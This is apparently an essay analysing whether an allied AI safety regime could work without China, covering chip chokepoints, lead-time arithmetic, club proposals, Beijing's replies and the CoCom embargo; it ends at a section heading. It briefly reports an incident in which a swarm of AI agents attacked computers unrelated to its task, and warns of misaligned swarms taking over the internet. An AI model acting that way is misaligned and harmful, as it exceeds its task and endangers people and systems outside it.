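# Whether an International AI Safety Regime Could Function Without China

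## What an AI safety regime would do, and what "without China" means

An international AI safety regime would be a set of rules and procedures that several governments follow to reduce the dangers of AI, including its use by criminals and terrorists and the possibility that people lose control of it. The United States and China build most of the world's leading AI models, and they are rivals. Some American proposals would therefore begin with the United States and its allies and leave China out, at least at first. Critics doubt that such rules can make anyone much safer while a power of China's size develops AI outside them.

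The dispute sharpened in September 2026, partly because the leaders of the American AI industry were asking both for the United States to keep its lead and for cooperation with China on safety. ABC News' *A global AI safety strategy depends on US-China cooperation* (2026) reports that OpenAI and Anthropic take both positions, citing national security as the reason to keep the lead, and that both restrict access to their products in China. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, made both requests in a September essay and again in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026). *Trump and Xi Jinping would both win the Nobel Peace Prize* (Ma, 2026) quotes Sam Altman of OpenAI as saying that shared standards and testing between just the United States and China would be "a wonderful accomplishment". Later that month, OpenAI called for an international coalition under American leadership. US officials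 were sounding out China about a hotline at the time, according to *OpenAI calls for global US-led coalition on AI safety* (Ruberry, 2026).

A country can consistently want a rival to be weaker and also want it to take part in negotiations. The economics blog Noahpinion argues that China is more likely to cooperate on safety if American capabilities are comfortably ahead. The World Internet Conference's *Advancing a Global Framework for AI Safety and Governance for the Well-being of Humanity* (2025), written by a group of experts led from Beijing and Cambridge, takes the opposite view. It argues that export controls have failed to stop AI from spreading and that the attitude behind them leaves less and less room for cooperation. Both are predictions about how a government reacts to pressure, and past embargoes are probably better evidence on that than either side's reasoning.

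The US and Chinese governments blame each other. In September three US security agencies accused six Chinese firms of industrial-scale distillation, which means training one model on another's outputs to copy its abilities (Stan, *China rejects the US distillation advisory as unfounded accusations and smears*, 2026). China's commerce ministry replied that the practice is normal and that the United States wants a monopoly on computing power (Xinhua, *China firmly opposes U.S. groundless allegations on Chinese AI firms*, 2026). When the US Commerce Department widened its licence requirements for advanced chips in November, China's foreign ministry called the rule economic coercion (Xinhua, *U.S. chip export restrictions "typical economic coercion"*, 2026).

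American leadership of a regime is not certain either. According to ABC News' *OpenAI, Anthropic CEOs at UN call for global cooperation on AI* (2026), President Trump told the United Nations in September that the United States "rejects" global attempts to regulate AI, one day before Altman and Amodei asked the Security Council for international cooperation. An allied regime could fail because the United States did not take part, before anyone learned whether it could work without China.

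### Regimes and clubs

States form a regime when several of them follow the same rules on one subject, even without a treaty. A club is a group of states that gives its members benefits and withholds them from outsiders, which gives states a reason to join. A supplier regime is an arrangement in which the states that make a sensitive technology restrict its export by common rules, and buyers have no vote.

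*Examining AI Safety as a Global Public Good* (Blomquist, Siegel and colleagues, 2025) applies the economics of public goods to AI safety, which helps explain why countries might want a safety club. A good is excludable if its owner can keep others from using it, and rivalrous if one user leaves less for the next. Public goods are neither. A low risk of world war, for example, benefits every country, including those that did nothing to bring it about. Club goods, such as satellite networks, are excludable but not rivalrous. Safety from AI catastrophes looks like a public good, so each country has a reason to let others provide it.

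A club deals with this free-riding by tying the public good to something it can withhold from non-members. *International Institutions for Advanced AI* (2023) suggests that a joint safety research project could publish its safety findings to the world but license its commercially valuable inventions to member states. A stricter approach is to withhold chips from non-members.

Blomquist and colleagues also use the economist Mancur Olson's idea of a "privileged group", meaning actors with enough resources and enough at stake to supply a public good whatever others do. Even if the United States and its allies were such a group, China's absence could still matter, because AI safety is largely the absence of a harm, and a single developer outside the rules can cause that harm by releasing a model the rules were meant to prevent. Blomquist and colleagues add that great powers acting on their own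 may set off more racing, which would undo part of the good they supply.

### Five tasks

People who ask whether a regime could function often have different jobs in mind. It might set standards, test models, warn of incidents, keep dangerous capabilities from people who would misuse them, or limit the development of frontier models (those among the most capable at a given time). According to *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026), an analysis of how AI could destroy civilisation, how well international measures work depends on whether they cover the actors and activities relevant to the hazard. That is a sensible test for all of these jobs, though the relevant actors differ from one job to another.

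**Setting standards** is the easiest task to do without China. A standard might specify which dangers a developer must assess before releasing a model, and governments can impose it on their own companies. OpenAI's *Building standards for the next phase of AI* asks only that national and international standards complement each other. China's absence begins to matter in other countries' markets. ABC News reported that Chinese developers are pursuing wide adoption of cheap, open models abroad, and a business in Jakarta that picks one gets whatever safeguards its developer put in. Members may also worry that standards will slow their own companies and give China an advantage. Astral Codex Ten's *Why AI Safety Won't Make America Lose The Race With China* argues that the effect of safety rules on the race is too small to matter and that even its direction is uncertain.

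**Testing** means measuring what a model can do, such as helping someone to make a pathogen, and whether its safeguards hold. Members can test their own companies' models without outside help. They can also test the many Chinese models that are open-weight, meaning that anyone can download, run and alter their trained parameters. They would need Chinese consent to examine a Chinese model that is still in training or that its owner keeps private. A government may hesitate to share its testing methods with a rival because, as Blomquist and colleagues point out, some safety work also advances capabilities. *In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?* (2025) weighed risks of this sort and identified two areas that may be suitable for cooperation, shared protocols and research into verification, meaning ways for one party to check what another is doing.

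**Warning of incidents** requires very little agreement. If a model being tested in China breaks into unrelated computers and nobody abroad hears of it, other countries lose the chance to defend themselves and to learn from what happened. A system without China would still collect its members' own incidents, but it would have a large gap in its information. China could fill that gap without joining anything. A telephone line would be enough, and the US government took steps towards an incident hotline with China in September 2026. Countries have a clear motive to share warnings. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026), which came out of a meeting of scientists from different parts of the world, says that no country benefits when AI incidents occur or when malicious actors gain new capabilities. A government may still prefer to hide an incident that embarrasses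 it or reveals how far its research has got.

**Keeping dangerous capabilities from misusers** is different, because one developer can undo everyone else's work. If every American and European developer blocked requests for help with a pathogen, and one Chinese developer released an open-weight model that answered them, a terrorist would use the Chinese model. Nobody can recall a model's weights once they are public. A careless developer in Texas or Paris could do the same harm, but a regime that included the United States and France could act against that developer. If Chinese models are some months behind, members at least have those months to repair vulnerable software and prepare other defences before the capability becomes freely available.

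**Limiting or slowing frontier development** is where an outsider matters most. Wagman (2026) argues in *The U.S. and China will never trust each other on AI* that restraint is rational only if each side is confident enough that the other is also constrained. Members that begin ahead could still slow down alone until the outsider catches up. Their lead is *L* months if the outsider, at its present pace, needs that long to reach the point where the members are now. If the members slow to a fraction *r* of the present pace and the outsider continues at a larger fraction *c*, the outsider catches up after *L*/(*c* − *r*) months. By then, the members have delayed their own progress by *L*(1 − *r*)/(*c* − *r*) months.

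If the outsider keeps up its full pace, *c* is 1 and the delay equals *L*, however much the members slow down. A hypothetical lead of six months would therefore give a delay of six months. If chip controls hold the outsider to three quarters of its full pace while the members go at half of theirs, the outsider needs 24 months to catch up, and the members gain 12 months of delay. This is the best argument for combining a slowdown with an embargo. The calculation is crude, because the outsider's pace may depend on what the members do. Followers learn from leaders, so the outsider may slow down when the leaders do, but it may also see an opportunity and spend more.

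The main disagreement is over how much time would be enough. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, thinks that even an extra year or two of safety research could greatly reduce the risk. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, replies that making the risk very small takes many years of slowdown, far longer than the American lead over China, so an international agreement is probably necessary. Allies with a good lead and a tight embargo might come close to managing without China if Amodei's estimate is right, but they would fall short if Lifland's is, and better chip controls would only narrow the gap.

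### Three ways of being outside

A regime "without China" could be one that excludes China, one that China refuses to join, or one whose rules China follows without being a member.

The members choose whether to exclude a government, and they can reverse that choice. Until they do, the excluded government has no obligations to them and a strong reason to build for itself whatever they withhold.

Refusal is harder for the members to fix than exclusion, which they can end by lifting the ban. Chinese officials do not object to international AI rules as such. According to Global Times' *China always participates in global AI governance with constructive, responsible attitude* (2026), foreign ministry spokesperson Guo Jiakun said in September 2026 that the United Nations should be the main channel for AI governance and that China was willing to keep talking to the United States through the two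 governments' new dialogue. A coalition under American leadership might invite China and still be refused. To change that, the members would have to change who runs the coalition, or how it is run.

The remaining possibility is compliance without membership. A Chinese company that wants to sell in a member's market has to meet that member's rules even if China has not joined the regime. A government can also adopt similar rules for its own reasons. The World Internet Conference report, for example, describes Chinese measures for labelling AI-generated content and assessing the safety of services that generate it. For members, such compliance can be nearly as good as having China join, but a non-member does not have to accept inspections and can stop complying without breaking an agreement.

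A country can be part of a regime for some tasks and outside it for others. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) proposes an international agency modeled on the nuclear inspectorate, a separate agreement on secure chips, and a US-led partnership of allies to develop frontier AI. A government could accept the agency's inspectors without belonging to the partnership. China's position was already mixed in autumn 2026, when American rules barred it from the best chips while American officials arranged to exchange warnings with it.

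### The chip supply chain

A club needs something valuable that it can withhold from nonmembers. In AI that is mainly compute, the computing power used to train and run models, which depends on chips that only a few firms can make. The supply chain for AI chips has several chokepoints, steps that so few firms can perform that their governments can deny them to others.

Nvidia, an American company, designs most of the world's AI chips, and AMD and Google, also American, design others. Their engineers lay out tens of billions of transistors with specialised software, most of which comes from the American companies Synopsys and Cadence and from Siemens, a German company whose chip-design software business is based largely in America. Huawei is the leading Chinese designer. Design is the weakest of the chokepoints because good engineers can work anywhere, but a design is of little use without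 a factory that can make the chip.

Nvidia does not manufacture its own chips. TSMC, in Taiwan, makes them by building up circuits layer by layer on discs of silicon, which takes months. Samsung in South Korea and Intel in the United States are the only other firms close to TSMC's level. SMIC, the main Chinese manufacturer, makes chips for Huawei with older equipment.

The finished processor then needs fast memory, because an AI chip spends much of its time fetching numbers and ordinary memory delivers them too slowly. High-bandwidth memory is faster because its chips are stacked right beside the processor, with thousands of connections working in parallel. The South Korean firms SK Hynix and Samsung and the American firm Micron make nearly all of it, and the Chinese firm CXMT is trying to catch up. Without high-bandwidth memory, a country cannot make competitive AI chips, even if it has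 plenty of processors.

The supply chain is narrowest among the firms that build the factories' machines. Lithography machines print circuit patterns on silicon with light, and a shorter wavelength allows finer lines. ASML in the Netherlands and Nikon in Japan sell the best deep ultraviolet (DUV) machines, which use light of 193 nanometres. Only ASML sells extreme ultraviolet (EUV) machines, which fire a laser at droplets of molten tin to produce light of 13.5 nanometres. A factory without EUV can get finer lines from a DUV machine by exposing the same layer several times, but this takes extra steps and spoils more chips. Factories also need machines for etching, coating and inspection, which come mostly from Applied Materials, Lam Research and KLA in the United States and Tokyo Electron in Japan.

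No single government controls the whole chip supply chain. The United States can stop Nvidia's sales by itself, but it needs cooperation from the Netherlands on EUV machines, South Korea on most of the memory, and Taiwan on fabrication. It can press them through extraterritorial control, applying its own export rules to foreign firms because their products use American technology, but this strains relations with allies.

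Anthropic, which campaigns for chip controls, argues in *2028* (2026) that the United States and its allies must stay ahead of China, and bases the argument mainly on compute. According to The Decoder, the paper cites an analysis that puts Huawei's total computing capacity in 2026 at four per cent of Nvidia's. The comparison leaves out any foreign chips that Chinese companies buy, smuggle or rent abroad, so it is a better measure of how far Chinese chip manufacturing is behind than of how much compute Chinese developers have.

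Chip controls directly serve only one of the five tasks, limiting frontier development. They help against misuse to the extent that they delay the outsider's models, though running a finished model takes far less compute than training it. For standards, testing and warnings, access to chips is at most bargaining leverage.

### Questions for comparing cases

Governments have run regimes with a major power outside them before, covering strategic goods, nuclear and missile technology, and ozone-depleting chemicals. They have also shut rivals out of space programmes. A different thing was scarce in each case, so the cases are useful for AI only if we ask the same questions about each.

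Past embargoes differed in who controlled the scarce input, how long the outsider took to find a substitute, and what leaked in the meantime through smuggling, resale or theft. A government that controls the input alone can maintain an embargo by its own decision, but several governments have to trust each other not to sell. The members' leverage lasts until the outsider finds a substitute, and for AI that period has to be compared with the years that safety research may need. AI can also leak in a way that machine tools could not, because anyone who obtains a model's parameters has the model itself.

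How much did the members lose in sales, and how much did they quarrel over burden-sharing, the division of a joint policy's costs among allies? Did the outsider later join? If it did, was that because of pressure or better terms? Those who want to pressure China into cooperating and those who expect pressure to prevent cooperation disagree on this last question.

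## Proposals for an allied AI club

People who want an allied club disagree about its purpose. Some would sell chips to any government that regulates its AI developers well enough. Others would put frontier development into one project owned jointly by the members, and others would use an embargo mainly to keep democracies ahead. The Carnegie Endowment (2024) describes the most exclusive version, a "strategy of control" that aims to keep cutting-edge AI within a small club of American allies. That club would certainly include Australia, Britain, Canada and New Zealand, which share intelligence with the United States in the Five Eyes partnership. The better-known plans all let outsiders gain by changing their conduct, but the conditions for joining vary widely.

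### Chips in return for regulation

*Chips for Peace* (O'Keefe, 2024) proposes that the United States and its democratic allies regulate frontier AI at home and share the benefits of safe AI with other countries, especially those that would otherwise miss out. They would also stop non-members from undercutting the arrangement, mainly through export controls on chips and cloud computing. The paper's model is President Eisenhower's December 1953 speech to the United Nations General Assembly, in which he said the United States, then the world leader in nuclear technology, would promote its peaceful uses while working to reduce the danger.

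The export controls are meant to stop developers from escaping the rules by moving to a country without any, since a country that cannot buy chips has little to offer them. Even a government with no frontier developers can do a lot of damage by letting traders resell chips to outsiders. Sharing the benefits, by providing good AI services on easy terms, gives such a government a reason to police those traders.

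*International Governance of Civilian AI* (2023), by Robert Trager and colleagues, proposes a new International AI Organization that would certify countries. The organization would check whether each government has adopted and enforces the agreed standards, and would leave governments to inspect individual companies. The United Nations' aviation agency audits national aviation authorities in much the same way. Members would refuse to import goods whose supply chains include AI from an uncertified country, and could also refuse to sell that country AI chips.

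China exports so much that losing customers could hurt it more than losing access to foreign chips, and an import ban would remain a threat even after China learned to make good chips itself. But the ban would be hard to enforce. Customs officers cannot tell whether engineers used an uncertified model to design a washing machine, and a ban on all such products would cover most of what China sells. Members would probably limit the ban to AI services and products that contain a model, which would be a much weaker threat. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* avoids this problem by restricting only chips, barring states without a certified system of frontier regulation from importing advanced ones.

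The certification scheme proposed by Trager and colleagues gives China the clearest way to join. China would have to pass an audit, but it would not have to change its form of government, and it would not have to open its military programmes because the scheme covers only civilian AI. That limit makes joining easier, but it also leaves out much of what American officials fear. The founders of O'Keefe's proposed club are democracies, so if China applied, they would also have to decide whether they wanted to admit an autocracy.

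Under any of these plans, China would have to accept standards that others had written and trust that it would get the chips once it complied. It has some reason to doubt that it would, because the United States restricts chips partly for military reasons, and even an excellent safety audit would not remove those.

### A project that the members own

Some writers propose that the members jointly build artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do nearly all the intellectual work that people do. The usual models for a joint project are the Manhattan Project, which built the atomic bomb, and CERN, the European physics laboratory. Forethought's *Intelsat as a Model for International AGI Governance* (2025), by William MacAskill and Rose Hadshar, proposes a commercial model instead, on the ground that people will probably use AGI mostly for business. Intelsat was an organisation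 through which many countries owned a global satellite network. In an Intelsat for AGI, countries would invest money and receive votes in proportion to their shares.

MacAskill set out a fuller design in January 2026, in Forethought's *What an international project to develop AGI should look like*, though he was unsure about some of the details. A small group of democracies would found the project and ban frontier training anywhere else. The United States would hold 52 per cent of the votes. MacAskill expects most of the benefit to come from giving the project a monopoly on AGI and from making it harder for the leading country to become a dictatorship. With no competitors to overtake it, the project can slow down when its models look dangerous.

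The design gives the United States a majority of the votes, presumably because it would not join otherwise. The United States would then win every vote that needed only a simple majority, so the other members need another kind of protection. The design protects them through strong security and divided control over the computing power and the models' parameters. If some of the data centres were in Japan and the Netherlands, for example, an American president could not easily take over the whole project.

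China would start outside the project and lose access to the members' chips. If the project succeeded, China would also lose its chance of building AGI first. MacAskill wants to give non-participants incentives to cooperate, and an organisation that issues shares could in principle sell some to China later. With the United States holding a majority, however, those shares would give China income and information but very little control.

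The monopoly is also incomplete. Members can ban rival projects on their own territory, but a Chinese project would continue unless China agreed to stop it or could not get the chips. Until then, the members would have only a head start over China. A reader's comment on *Intelsat as a Model for International AGI Governance* suggests that a multinational project might also find it hard or impossible to keep its technology from leaking. Each new member brings money and legitimacy, but also more people whom a foreign intelligence service could recruit.

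### Staying ahead of China

Dario Amodei proposed a more openly competitive club, which he called an "entente", in *Machines of Loving Grace* (2024). A coalition of democracies would secure its chip supply, increase its computing power quickly and deny its adversaries chips and chipmaking equipment. It would use the resulting AI to gain military superiority, and it would offer the benefits of AI to a growing number of countries that supported it. Its isolated adversaries would eventually do better to accept the same bargain and stop competing.

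China could therefore join the entente, but only by conceding the contest, and a government would probably accept Amodei's condition only if it thought it had already lost. Under a certification scheme, China would only have to regulate its laboratories, which is a much smaller demand.

In early 2026, in *The Adolescence of Technology*, Amodei still argued that stopping AI, or even slowing it substantially, was untenable because authoritarian countries would carry on. By September he was asking for a slowdown, for two reasons. First, AI had been advancing much faster since the summer because models were helping to build their successors, a process called recursive self-improvement. Second, in an incident involving OpenAI and Hugging Face, a swarm of AI agents had attacked computers unrelated to its task. Amodei feared that an equally misaligned but more capable swarm could take over the internet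 within six to twelve months.

Amodei's plan begins with embedded evaluators, outsiders who would work inside each company with nearly the same access as employees and check whether it kept its safety commitments. Anthropic adopted this step immediately, without waiting for others. Companies in democratic countries would then agree on common standards and on limits to the speed of development, with help from governments where the law makes such agreements difficult. Democratic governments would also try to reach an agreement with authoritarian ones, to the extent that they could verify compliance. Amodei does not insist on this order.

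In November, Amodei turned the plan into principles for legislation. *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (Mowshowitz, 2026) lists them as risk assessment, testing and auditing, embedded evaluators, a speed limit on AI that improves AI, and pacing itself. The speed limit would make a company wait 60 to 90 days before using a new frontier model to improve the next one. *AI: Dario's 'Pacing 2.0'* (Parekh, 2026) reports that Anthropic itself adopted a 14-day wait and delayed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks.

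Competition with China limits how far the plan's members may slow down. Shultz (2026) quotes the passage critically in *Dario Amodei Anoints Himself U.S. Secretary of State and Ambassador to China*. In it, Amodei argues that any slowdown should be "limited by the lead" that American companies have over authoritarian regimes, chiefly the Chinese Communist Party. If they slow by more, he expects Chinese projects to pull ahead and run the misalignment risks that American companies are trying to prevent. Even if those projects avoided an accident, he argues, China could then dominate democracies militarily, for instance with AI-driven drones.

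According to Stan (2026), in *Beijing calls Amodei’s AI slowdown plan a Cold War script*, Amodei would protect the lead by denying China chips and chipmaking equipment and by cracking down on smuggling and on Chinese use of data centres abroad. He would also act against distillation and improve security at the AI companies.

The embargo in Amodei's plan serves a different purpose from the one in *Chips for Peace* or a certification scheme, where members supply chips to an outsider as a reward for complying. Amodei's embargo gives members time to slow down. Lifting it would reduce that time, unless China had also agreed to slow down and members could check that it did. The same embargo cannot easily serve both purposes, because a government that expects to face it whatever its laboratories do has no reason to regulate them for the sake of chips.

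### How long a lead lasts

Amodei's limit is a quantity, so the earlier calculation of how long a lead lasts shows what the limit would allow. Here *s* is now the members' speed and *r* is the outsider's, and the lead lasts *L*/(*r* − *s*) months. If *r* is no greater than *s*, the outsider never catches up. The numbers are only illustrative, and the lead *L* is eight months in every row.

| Members' speed (*s*) | Outsider's speed (*r*) | Months until the lead is gone | Months of delay gained |
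|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1 | 16 | 8 |
| 0 (a full halt) | 1 | 8 | 8 |
| 0 (a full halt) | 0.6 | about 13 | about 13 |
| 0.5 | 0.6 | 80 | 40 |

The members gain more time than their lead only if something slows the outsider, which is why Amodei wants the chip controls. The long lead in the last row depends on a difference of 0.1 between two speeds that nobody can measure so exactly. If the outsider's true speed were 0.7, the lead would last 40 months, and at 0.8 it would last 27.

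Members who want to stay ahead also cannot use up the whole lead. If they keep two months in reserve, they can work at half speed for 12 months while an outsider works at full speed. *r* could also rise above 1 if Chinese models begin to speed up Chinese research as American models have sped up American research. At an *r* of 1.5, a full halt would use up the entire eight-month lead in little more than five months.

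Anthropic's own steps are small by this measure, since six weeks is less than a fifth of an eight-month lead. The legal wait of 60 to 90 days would take up more of the lead because it would apply to each new frontier model. Three or four such waits would use up the lead if each one delayed progress by its full length. The actual delay would probably be shorter, since people and older models would continue to do research during each wait.

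So far, we have treated the outsider's speed as independent of the members', but an outsider that reads their papers, hires their staff and distils their models will tend to slow down when they do. Seth (2026), in *US hardens AI stance on China as Anthropic calls for extending lead*, reports Anthropic's complaint that Chinese rivals are closing the gap quickly through unauthorised distillation. We can write the outsider's speed as *r* = *a* + *bs*, where *s* is the members' speed, *a* is the speed the outsider would reach alone, and *b* is how much of the members' speed it picks up by copying.

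Suppose that 0.6 of the outsider's speed comes from its own work (*a*) and 0.4 from copying the members (*b*). While the members go at full speed, so does the outsider, and the lead stays at eight months. If the members drop to half speed, the outsider drops to 0.8 and the lead lasts about 27 months, compared with 16 against an independent rival. If they halt, the outsider drops to 0.6 and the lead lasts about 13 months, compared with eight. In both cases the slowdown gains the members about 13 months of delay against a copier, but only eight against an independent rival.

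This is a little too optimistic, because the outsider can keep copying existing models after the members stop making new ones. If its gains from copying shrink only as the gap closes, a full halt lasts about ten months with the same starting numbers. But the more China depends on copying, the weaker the warning that it would pull ahead. Copying can help it catch up with the leaders, but it can pass them only by working at its own speed, here 0.6, which the members can match without returning to full pace.

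The calculation also assumes that a country has a single overall lead in AI. *The Race to What?* (Bauschard, 2026) points out that one country can have the best model while another has better robots or more AI in its factories, and that drones need minerals, components and engineers as well as software. Bauschard would ask which difference in capability lets one side do something to the other, and whether it lasts beyond the next release. An eight-month lead in general models might amount to a lead of years in cyberattack and no lead in drones.

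Some dangers depend little on who leads. Suppose that AI becomes able to guide an amateur through making a pathogen after another 12 months of progress at the former pace. An outsider eight months behind would get there in 20 months at that pace. A slowdown by the members would not change that date unless the outsider is copying them. Chip controls that held the outsider to 60% of the former pace would push the date back to about 33 months.

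If a Chinese laboratory loses control of a model that can spread across the internet, people in the United States are in danger whether that laboratory is ahead of its American competitors or behind them. Safety research by the club's members reduces this risk only if the Chinese laboratory uses it. Of the two dangers that Amodei sees in a Chinese lead, military domination depends on who is ahead, but a misalignment accident could also happen in a laboratory that is behind.

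### A race that nobody controls

The physicist Max Tegmark rejects the entente strategy. An entente would seek military superiority by building powerful AI, which is an advantage only if the entente can control it. Tegmark (2024) argues in *The Hopium Wars* that nobody knows how to control AGI, so if the United States races China to build it, "the only winners will be machines". He calls this a suicide race because, unlike in an ordinary arms race, both sides lose if either finishes. He proposes that each country, out of self-interest, hold its own companies to safety standards and develop AI as controllable tools.

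The argument assumes that the winner would probably lose control of its AI, and that China would hold back, out of self-interest or by agreement, if the United States did. If the second assumption is wrong, American restraint might only change which country builds the uncontrollable system. In *The Adolescence of Technology*, Amodei rejects the second assumption, arguing that AI's economic and military value is too great and that nobody has a way to enforce a halt. The Center for American Progress reports that Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said in September 2026 that the United States cannot pause "because the Chinese won't pause". The Center nevertheless urges the administration to discuss pacing with China.

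Amodei disputes the other premise too. He thinks a pause in 2023 would have been useless because the models of the time were too weak for anyone to learn much from them about the dangers of strong ones, whereas research on present models could make AGI much easier to control. Mowshowitz complains, fairly, that Amodei asserts rather than argues that AI will turn out well if everyone does their job.

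Even so, the September essay moves partway towards Tegmark's position. The coalition proposed in 2024 was meant to expand its computing power as fast as it could, whereas the one proposed in 2026 would slow down as far as its lead allows. Amodei and Tegmark still disagree about what the members should do once that lead is gone. Amodei would have them speed up again, which on Tegmark's view would make the race as dangerous as before.

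A race can also be dangerous before anyone wins it. Bauschard cites a 2025 report by FP Analytics, the research arm of *Foreign Policy* magazine, which warned that China might act if it believed American companies were close to AGI. It could move against Taiwan or try to disrupt the American effort before the advantage became permanent. An attack on Taiwan would also cut off most of the members' own chip supply, so the club has a selfish reason not to frighten China too much.

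How long the members would face that danger depends on when the contest ends. In May 2026, Anthropic argued that only a limited time remained to set the terms of the competition. ChinAI's *Anthropic’s Dogma on US-China AI Competition* replies that Amodei made a similar case in January 2025, when he expected transformative AI in 2026 or 2027, and questions why the date had become 2028. A slip of a year or two is small for a forecast of this kind and does not show that transformative AI is far away. But an embargo that works for two years may fail in the fifth, and its supporters rarely say what they would do then.

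Some Chinese engineers feel the same pressure to race. In *How Chinese AI Radicalizes*, Zhang (2026) translates a blog post by Liu Shengyu, a DeepSeek researcher who expects AI to match his own skills within a year. Liu writes that if he slowed down, other companies' models would take his job anyway, so he has no choice but to join the "cruel arms race". He also doesn't trust Anthropic and OpenAI to supply the best AI openly and cheaply. One engineer's post is weak evidence about the Chinese government, but Liu's reason for carrying on closely resembles Bessent's.

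### Agreements that start with China

If the second premise of Tegmark's argument is the doubtful one, an agreement with China is the obvious remedy. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis et al., 2025) contains a draft. It comes from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, an American organisation that has long warned of human extinction from AI. Under the draft, the United States and China would lead a coalition that limits the scale of AI training and bans research that advances towards superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people. Everyone could keep using existing safe AI.

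Much of Scher and colleagues' draft concerns verification, because they do not assume that the two governments trust each other. The draft even prohibits research that would make the agreement harder to verify. For example, a method for training powerful models on a few ordinary computers would make inspections of large data centres pointless.

In the lead arithmetic, the agreement would bring *r* and *s* close to zero together, so the members would keep their lead. The agreement could also survive some cheating. If a secret Chinese project moved at a tenth of the former pace, it would need 80 months to make up an eight-month gap. Inspectors would have to keep secret projects small, but they would not have to find every hidden computer. They would also have to worry about better algorithms, which let a small project do the work of a larger one.

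The draft's main weakness is political, and Scher and colleagues concede that the will to adopt it does not yet exist. An allied club can begin with export controls the United States already has, while this agreement needs the United States and China to stop something each considers vital. A club is therefore easier to start, but that is a poor reason to prefer it if safety requires decades of delay.

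*Slowing Down the Race to Superintelligence* proposes a more modest bargain, in which the United States and China would each limit the gigawatts of new data centres they build. It argues that recursive self-improvement needs huge additions of computing power, so even a crude limit would delay it considerably. Large data centres are also easier to find than research teams. China might object that equal limits on new construction would preserve the American advantage. Bauschard cites estimates that the United States has more than ten times as many data centres as China, although the counts depend on how a data centre is defined.

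### Beijing's answer to Amodei

Amodei accepts that pacing AI development worldwide would require China's cooperation. The Straits Times' *China’s Global Times blasts Anthropic’s calls to slow AI as ‘Cold War’* (2026) reports that he called the possibility that China would refuse to slow down the "toughest dilemma" of his proposal. China responded within two days of the essay. *Beijing hits back at Anthropic CEO’s call to curb China's AI development* (Castillo and Chan, 2026) reports that foreign ministry spokesperson Guo Jiakun said all parties should work together on AI and that fearmongering and confrontation would only disrupt its governance.

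An editorial in the state-run newspaper Global Times was harsher, calling the essay a "Cold War playbook" whose real aim was to hold back Chinese AI and keep China out of global governance. The newspaper also argued on safety grounds that excluding China would raise the risk of losing control of AI, thereby accepting that loss of control is a danger.

Global Times also interviewed three Chinese researchers, whose objections Stan summarises. Xiang Ligang, who comments on technology policy, said that Amodei admits he will need China's cooperation while openly trying to slow China down. Xiao Qian of Tsinghua University said that Anthropic competes with Chinese open-source models and so has a commercial interest in restricting them. Liu Shaoshan of the Shenzhen Institute argued that once people describe AI as deciding national security and the future of civilisation, an AI company becomes "strategic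 infrastructure" and is no longer an ordinary business.

Xiao's point is true, but it does not show that Amodei is wrong, since a company can profit from a policy that is also good for the world. Xiang's point is harder to answer. Pressure and negotiation can go together, but in September 2026 the embargo was the only part of Amodei's plan that China could observe. The chip controls were already law, while President Trump had dismissed the slowdown, saying that "whoever wins AI wins".

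Shultz objects that Amodei implies, without evidence, that people in China do not care about losing control of AI. In an interview with CBS News, Amodei conceded only that the United States and China could probably agree to ban using AI to make biological weapons. Chinese officials have shown interest in more than that. Castillo and Chan report that the head of China's Ministry of State Security called for faster work on a system to prevent and manage AI security risks. ABC News reported that Cui Tiankai, a former Chinese ambassador to the United States, told a defence conference in Beijing in the week of the dispute that the two countries should build up their dialogue on AI.

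The speakers gave up nothing by making these remarks, which do not commit China to slowing down. Later that month, American officials explored a hotline with China despite the essay and the chip controls, so an embargo does not rule out all cooperation. But China would be making a far larger concession if it limited its own models during the embargo.

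## CoCom: the Western embargo on communist countries, 1949–1994

Between 1950 and 1994, the United States and its allies restricted sales of strategic goods and technology to the Soviet Union, China and other communist countries through the Coordinating Committee for Multilateral Export Controls, known as CoCom. CoCom was a regime of supplier countries with two major powers outside it, and it is the closest precedent for an allied embargo on chips.

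### How the committee worked

CoCom had no treaty, and in *Multilateral Export Control Policy* (1979), the Office of Technology Assessment, which advised the US Congress, doubted that the members had ever written their agreement down. The United States, Britain, France, Italy, Belgium, the Netherlands and Luxembourg began meeting in Paris in January 1950. Canada, West Germany, Norway and Denmark joined within months, and Japan joined in 1953. The members kept the committee's work secret, partly because debate in their own parliaments might have forced some of them to leave.

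CoCom's members kept three lists: one for arms, one for nuclear materials and reactors, and one for industrial goods with both civilian and military uses, such as computers and jet engines. They argued mostly about the industrial list, which had three grades of control. Members agreed not to sell the most sensitive goods without permission. They could sell a second group up to a fixed quantity, and a third in any quantity if they monitored how the buyer used the goods and reported the sale.

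A firm that wanted to sell an embargoed item had to ask its government to request an exception. Delegates considered these requests every week, and since approval had to be unanimous, each member had a veto over the others' sales. Hardly anyone but the United States used the veto. In 1977 the members considered 1,087 requests and rejected 31, and the United States objected in 30 of those cases. But American firms made about half of the requests, many of them for computers, and Europeans thought it hypocritical of Washington to lecture them about vigilance. The embargo was probably stricter than the number of rejections suggests, because firms seldom apply for a licence they expect to be refused.

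CoCom could not punish anyone. Each government enforced the rules through its own export law, customs officers and police, and a government could avoid a refusal by not asking for approval. *The Toshiba-Kongsberg Incident* (Wrubel, 1989) describes how Cyril Bath, an American toolmaker, applied in 1976 to sell ten metal-forming presses to the Soviet Union. The US government refused, then changed its mind when it learned that the Soviets could get such presses from France, and took the case to CoCom. The committee rejected the sale because France had never admitted to selling any.

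At first the allies had a strong financial reason to take part. The United States gave Western Europe almost $6.3 billion in aid in 1949, when Western Europe's total trade with Eastern Europe came to about $1.8 billion. In the Battle Act of 1951, the United States threatened to end aid to any country that sold embargoed goods to the communist bloc, but it never carried out the threat. By 1955 the trade was worth more than the aid. The allies stayed in CoCom anyway, because they agreed that the Soviet armed forces were dangerous and because membership cost them little when the committee approved nearly every request.

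### The stricter embargo on China

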